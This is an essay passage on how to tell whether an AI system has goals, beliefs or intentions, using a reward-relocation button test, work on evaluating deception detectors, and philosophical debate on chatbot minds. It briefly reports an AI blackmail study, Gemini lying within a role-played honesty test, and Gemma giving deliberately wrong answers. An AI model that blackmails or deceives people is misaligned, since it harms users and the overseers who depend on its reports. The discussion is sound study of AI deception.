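| After the reward moves to B | Cost of "it seeks the reward" | Cost of "it outputs A" |
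|---|---|---|
| The system picks A in 90% of trials | 3.0 bits | 0.47 bits |
| The system picks B in 90% of trials | 0.47 bits | 3.0 bits |
| The system picks each half the time | 1.74 bits | 1.74 bits |

Ten trials are enough to distinguish the two descriptions. If the system picks A nine times and B once, the habit description makes that result 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as probable as the goal description does. If it picks B nine times and A once, the same ratio favours the goal description. In the last row, both descriptions predict the results less well than a coin toss would, and the observer should drop both.

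MacDermott and colleagues' score distinguishes a system that follows the reward from one that always picks A only when it covers both arrangements. While the reward stays at A, both systems score 0.53 bits for seeking it. If the reward is at A in half the trials and at B in the other half, the system that follows it still scores 0.53 bits, and the one that always picks A scores zero.

Anthropic's blackmail study had a similar structure. Removing GPT-4.1's assigned goal while keeping the threat of replacement showed which description of the model better predicted its behavior.

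The example has two weak points. First, a system that seeks the reward but hasn't noticed the move will also keep picking A, so "it seeks the reward and believes it is still at A" takes 0.47 bits, the same as the habit. Second, a system that switches to B may only have a more elaborate habit, such as outputting whichever letter the prompt mentions near the word "reward". The experimenter can test for that by changing something else, for instance by rewiring the buttons so that pressing A delivers whatever is at B. Each such change adds a clause to the list of habits, while the goal stays three words long. Once the list is long enough, Dennett would call the goal a real pattern.

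### Why chatbots are hard to test

The button experiment works because the experimenter knows what the reward is and can make sure that the system has noticed the move. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why neither is easy with a language model. In their account, we can work out any one of beliefs, desires and actions from the other two. We can usually guess what an animal wants, so we can infer its beliefs from its actions. For example, a hungry dog that walks past unattended meat probably hasn't noticed it. With a language model, we know neither the desires nor the beliefs. They compare the proposal that a model wants to minimise its penalty in training to the claim that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness, which animals don't think about.

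Experimenters also can't be sure what a prompt does to a model's beliefs. The three researchers gave Google's Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. When they questioned Gemini, they found it very difficult to get it to say otherwise. A prompt telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie.

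They contrast this with a scenario from a published honesty test, in which the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, like a novelist narrating a scene. When the researchers told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always identified itself correctly. Both prompts assigned the model an identity, but the earlier one seems to have changed its beliefs, while the secret service prompt seems to have started a story. Writing "the reward is now at B" to move the reward may likewise change the model's beliefs or start a story.

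The last difficulty is that a chatbot can act only by producing text. We catch human liars when they act against what they said, like a cook who swears that the fish is fresh but won't eat it. When a chatbot contradicts itself, we have two statements and no separate action to show which one it believes. AI agents provide more evidence because they also do things like move money and delete files. But the three researchers warn that behaviour outside the laboratory also has more competing explanations.

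Their best suggestion follows the same logic as moving the reward. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If the owner is plainly sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, the learned habit is the better guess. With a chatbot, one can change what the user already knows and see whether the false statement changes accordingly.

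Sometimes a model's own output is evidence about whether a description of its goals is right. A user asked Gemma 3, another Google model, to answer a question about viruses with a single letter, and told it that the right answer would help him build a weapon. It frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. If it had been trying to deceive him, we would expect it not to reveal this. The researchers think it more likely that the model had conflicting tendencies to refuse and to follow the instruction to give a letter.

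### Whether a useful description is also true

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions exactly when the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, if a system follows the reward through every change, and wanting the reward explains this well, then it wants the reward. Many people think this standard is too easy to meet.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, sets the dispute aside by speaking of "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. He proposes that the quasi-belief belongs to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the model or the hardware. On this view, if a thousand customers ask about their refunds, there are a thousand such entities, and those that told the truth are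 not responsible for the false answers of others.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the quasi-belief vocabulary useful but sets out its main limitation. Chalmers defines a quasi-belief as interpretationists define a belief, but he acknowledges that his definition is a stipulation. Two people who disagree about whether chatbots have beliefs can therefore accept all the same sentences about quasi-beliefs without settling their disagreement. This is convenient in a research paper, but few newspaper readers would know what "the chatbot quasi-lied" meant, and an editor would soon cut the prefix.

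Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever see no need for a prefix. Their "Whole Hog Thesis", quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, that can know, desire and wonder. According to Freire and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever point out that the impression of talking to someone soon wore off with ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, but lasts through long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that a more convincing performance might just be a stronger version of the same illusion.

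The illusion is a real possibility, but a long conversation can be more than a performance. If the user keeps changing the circumstances and the chatbot's replies keep fitting one set of beliefs, the user is running a rough version of the button test. The weakest part of the thesis is "on a par with humans". Gemini apparently came to believe that the name it was told to use was its own, which a person given the same instruction usually wouldn't. DeVita objects generally, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that interpretationism credits artificial systems with too many mental states, and this objection applies to the thesis most of all.

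Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue more cautiously from one puzzle. They first defend the view that a language model is like a photocopier, whose copies of the name "Shakespeare" refer to the poet only because the name did so in a person's original. They then describe asking ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died on the scaffold when the Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so the model can't have copied the reference.

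The simplest explanation, they suggest, is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. They claim that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should become more confident that the model has intentions, though they don't conclude outright that it does. For example, if someone gives interpretationism a 30% chance, and the puzzle raises the probability of intentions on that view from 50% to 90%, their overall confidence should rise by 12 percentage points.

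*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* rejects the puzzle's starting point because language models can't plausibly have the right kind of intentions, so their words mean nothing. But this assumes an answer to the question at issue, which is whether they have such intentions. A better objection comes from Shanahan's game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot gives consistent answers without ever settling on an object. Robespierre's ally Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and died in the same way. If the model intended Robespierre, regenerating the final reveal should produce his name nearly every time. If it often produces Saint-Just instead, the name had no settled reference, and "intended" was wrong.

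Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks that the usefulness of treating a system as an agent is evidence of its agency but doesn't define agency. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. List argues that if we can't explain a system well without treating it as an agent, that is a good reason to think it is one, much as the success of explanations that assume gravity is a reason to believe in gravity. He answers the objection that the system is really just an algorithm by arguing that a true lower-level description doesn't make a higher-level one false. A computer is also just electricity in microchips, but software engineers couldn't do without descriptions of applications.

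The analogy is flawed because a licence is good evidence only because examiners have watched people drive, whereas nobody has an independent check on which machines are agents. We therefore don't know how often the need for agentive explanations correctly indicates an agent. That need may also be temporary, since researchers who learn to predict a model from its internal features could stop needing agentive explanations without any change in the model. List can accept that, since evidence may be overturned, but the possibility makes "we can't do without agentive explanations" a weaker argument for a system that people have studied for only a few years.

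Tests that examine more than behaviour could reduce this problem. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. In the button example, one would find a state inside the system that encodes where the reward is, change it, and see whether the system goes to the wrong button. A large enough table of stored answers could pass the behavioural test but would have no such state to change.

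Freire and colleagues are the most sceptical of this group. They accept that the intentional stance can be useful, but they hold that its usefulness doesn't show what a system really is, and that claims of real intention need independent support. Taken strictly, this would also undermine the claim that a dog wants its dinner, because people have little to go on there besides how useful the explanation is. Freire and colleagues list other features that would be relevant, such as generating its own goals and taking part in joint activity, but the evidence that a system has these would also come largely from how well they explain what it does. Freire and colleagues are right if they mean that a few accurate predictions aren't enough. Their position also allows a writer to use "the agent was trying to pass" to predict the agent's behaviour.

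### Consciousness

A system can pass every test in this section without feeling anything. The triangle that moved straight to the balloon qualified as an agent, though nobody supposes it had feelings. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' idea of agency but calls it "functional agency" to distinguish it from agency that involves experience. Interpretationists likewise ascribe beliefs on the basis of behaviour, regardless of any inner experience.

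Freire and colleagues treat consciousness separately too, and cite two surveys of expert opinion about it. In a 2020 survey, about 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, the median AI researcher gave a 1% chance that a system with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034.

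A reporter can use "wanted", "believed" and "tried" to predict what a chatbot will do, and moving the reward can show that the prediction is wrong. "Suffered" and "enjoyed" are claims about experience, which no result with the two buttons would support. "Was desperate" could be a prediction or a claim about experience, so a reporter who uses it needs to make clear which is meant.
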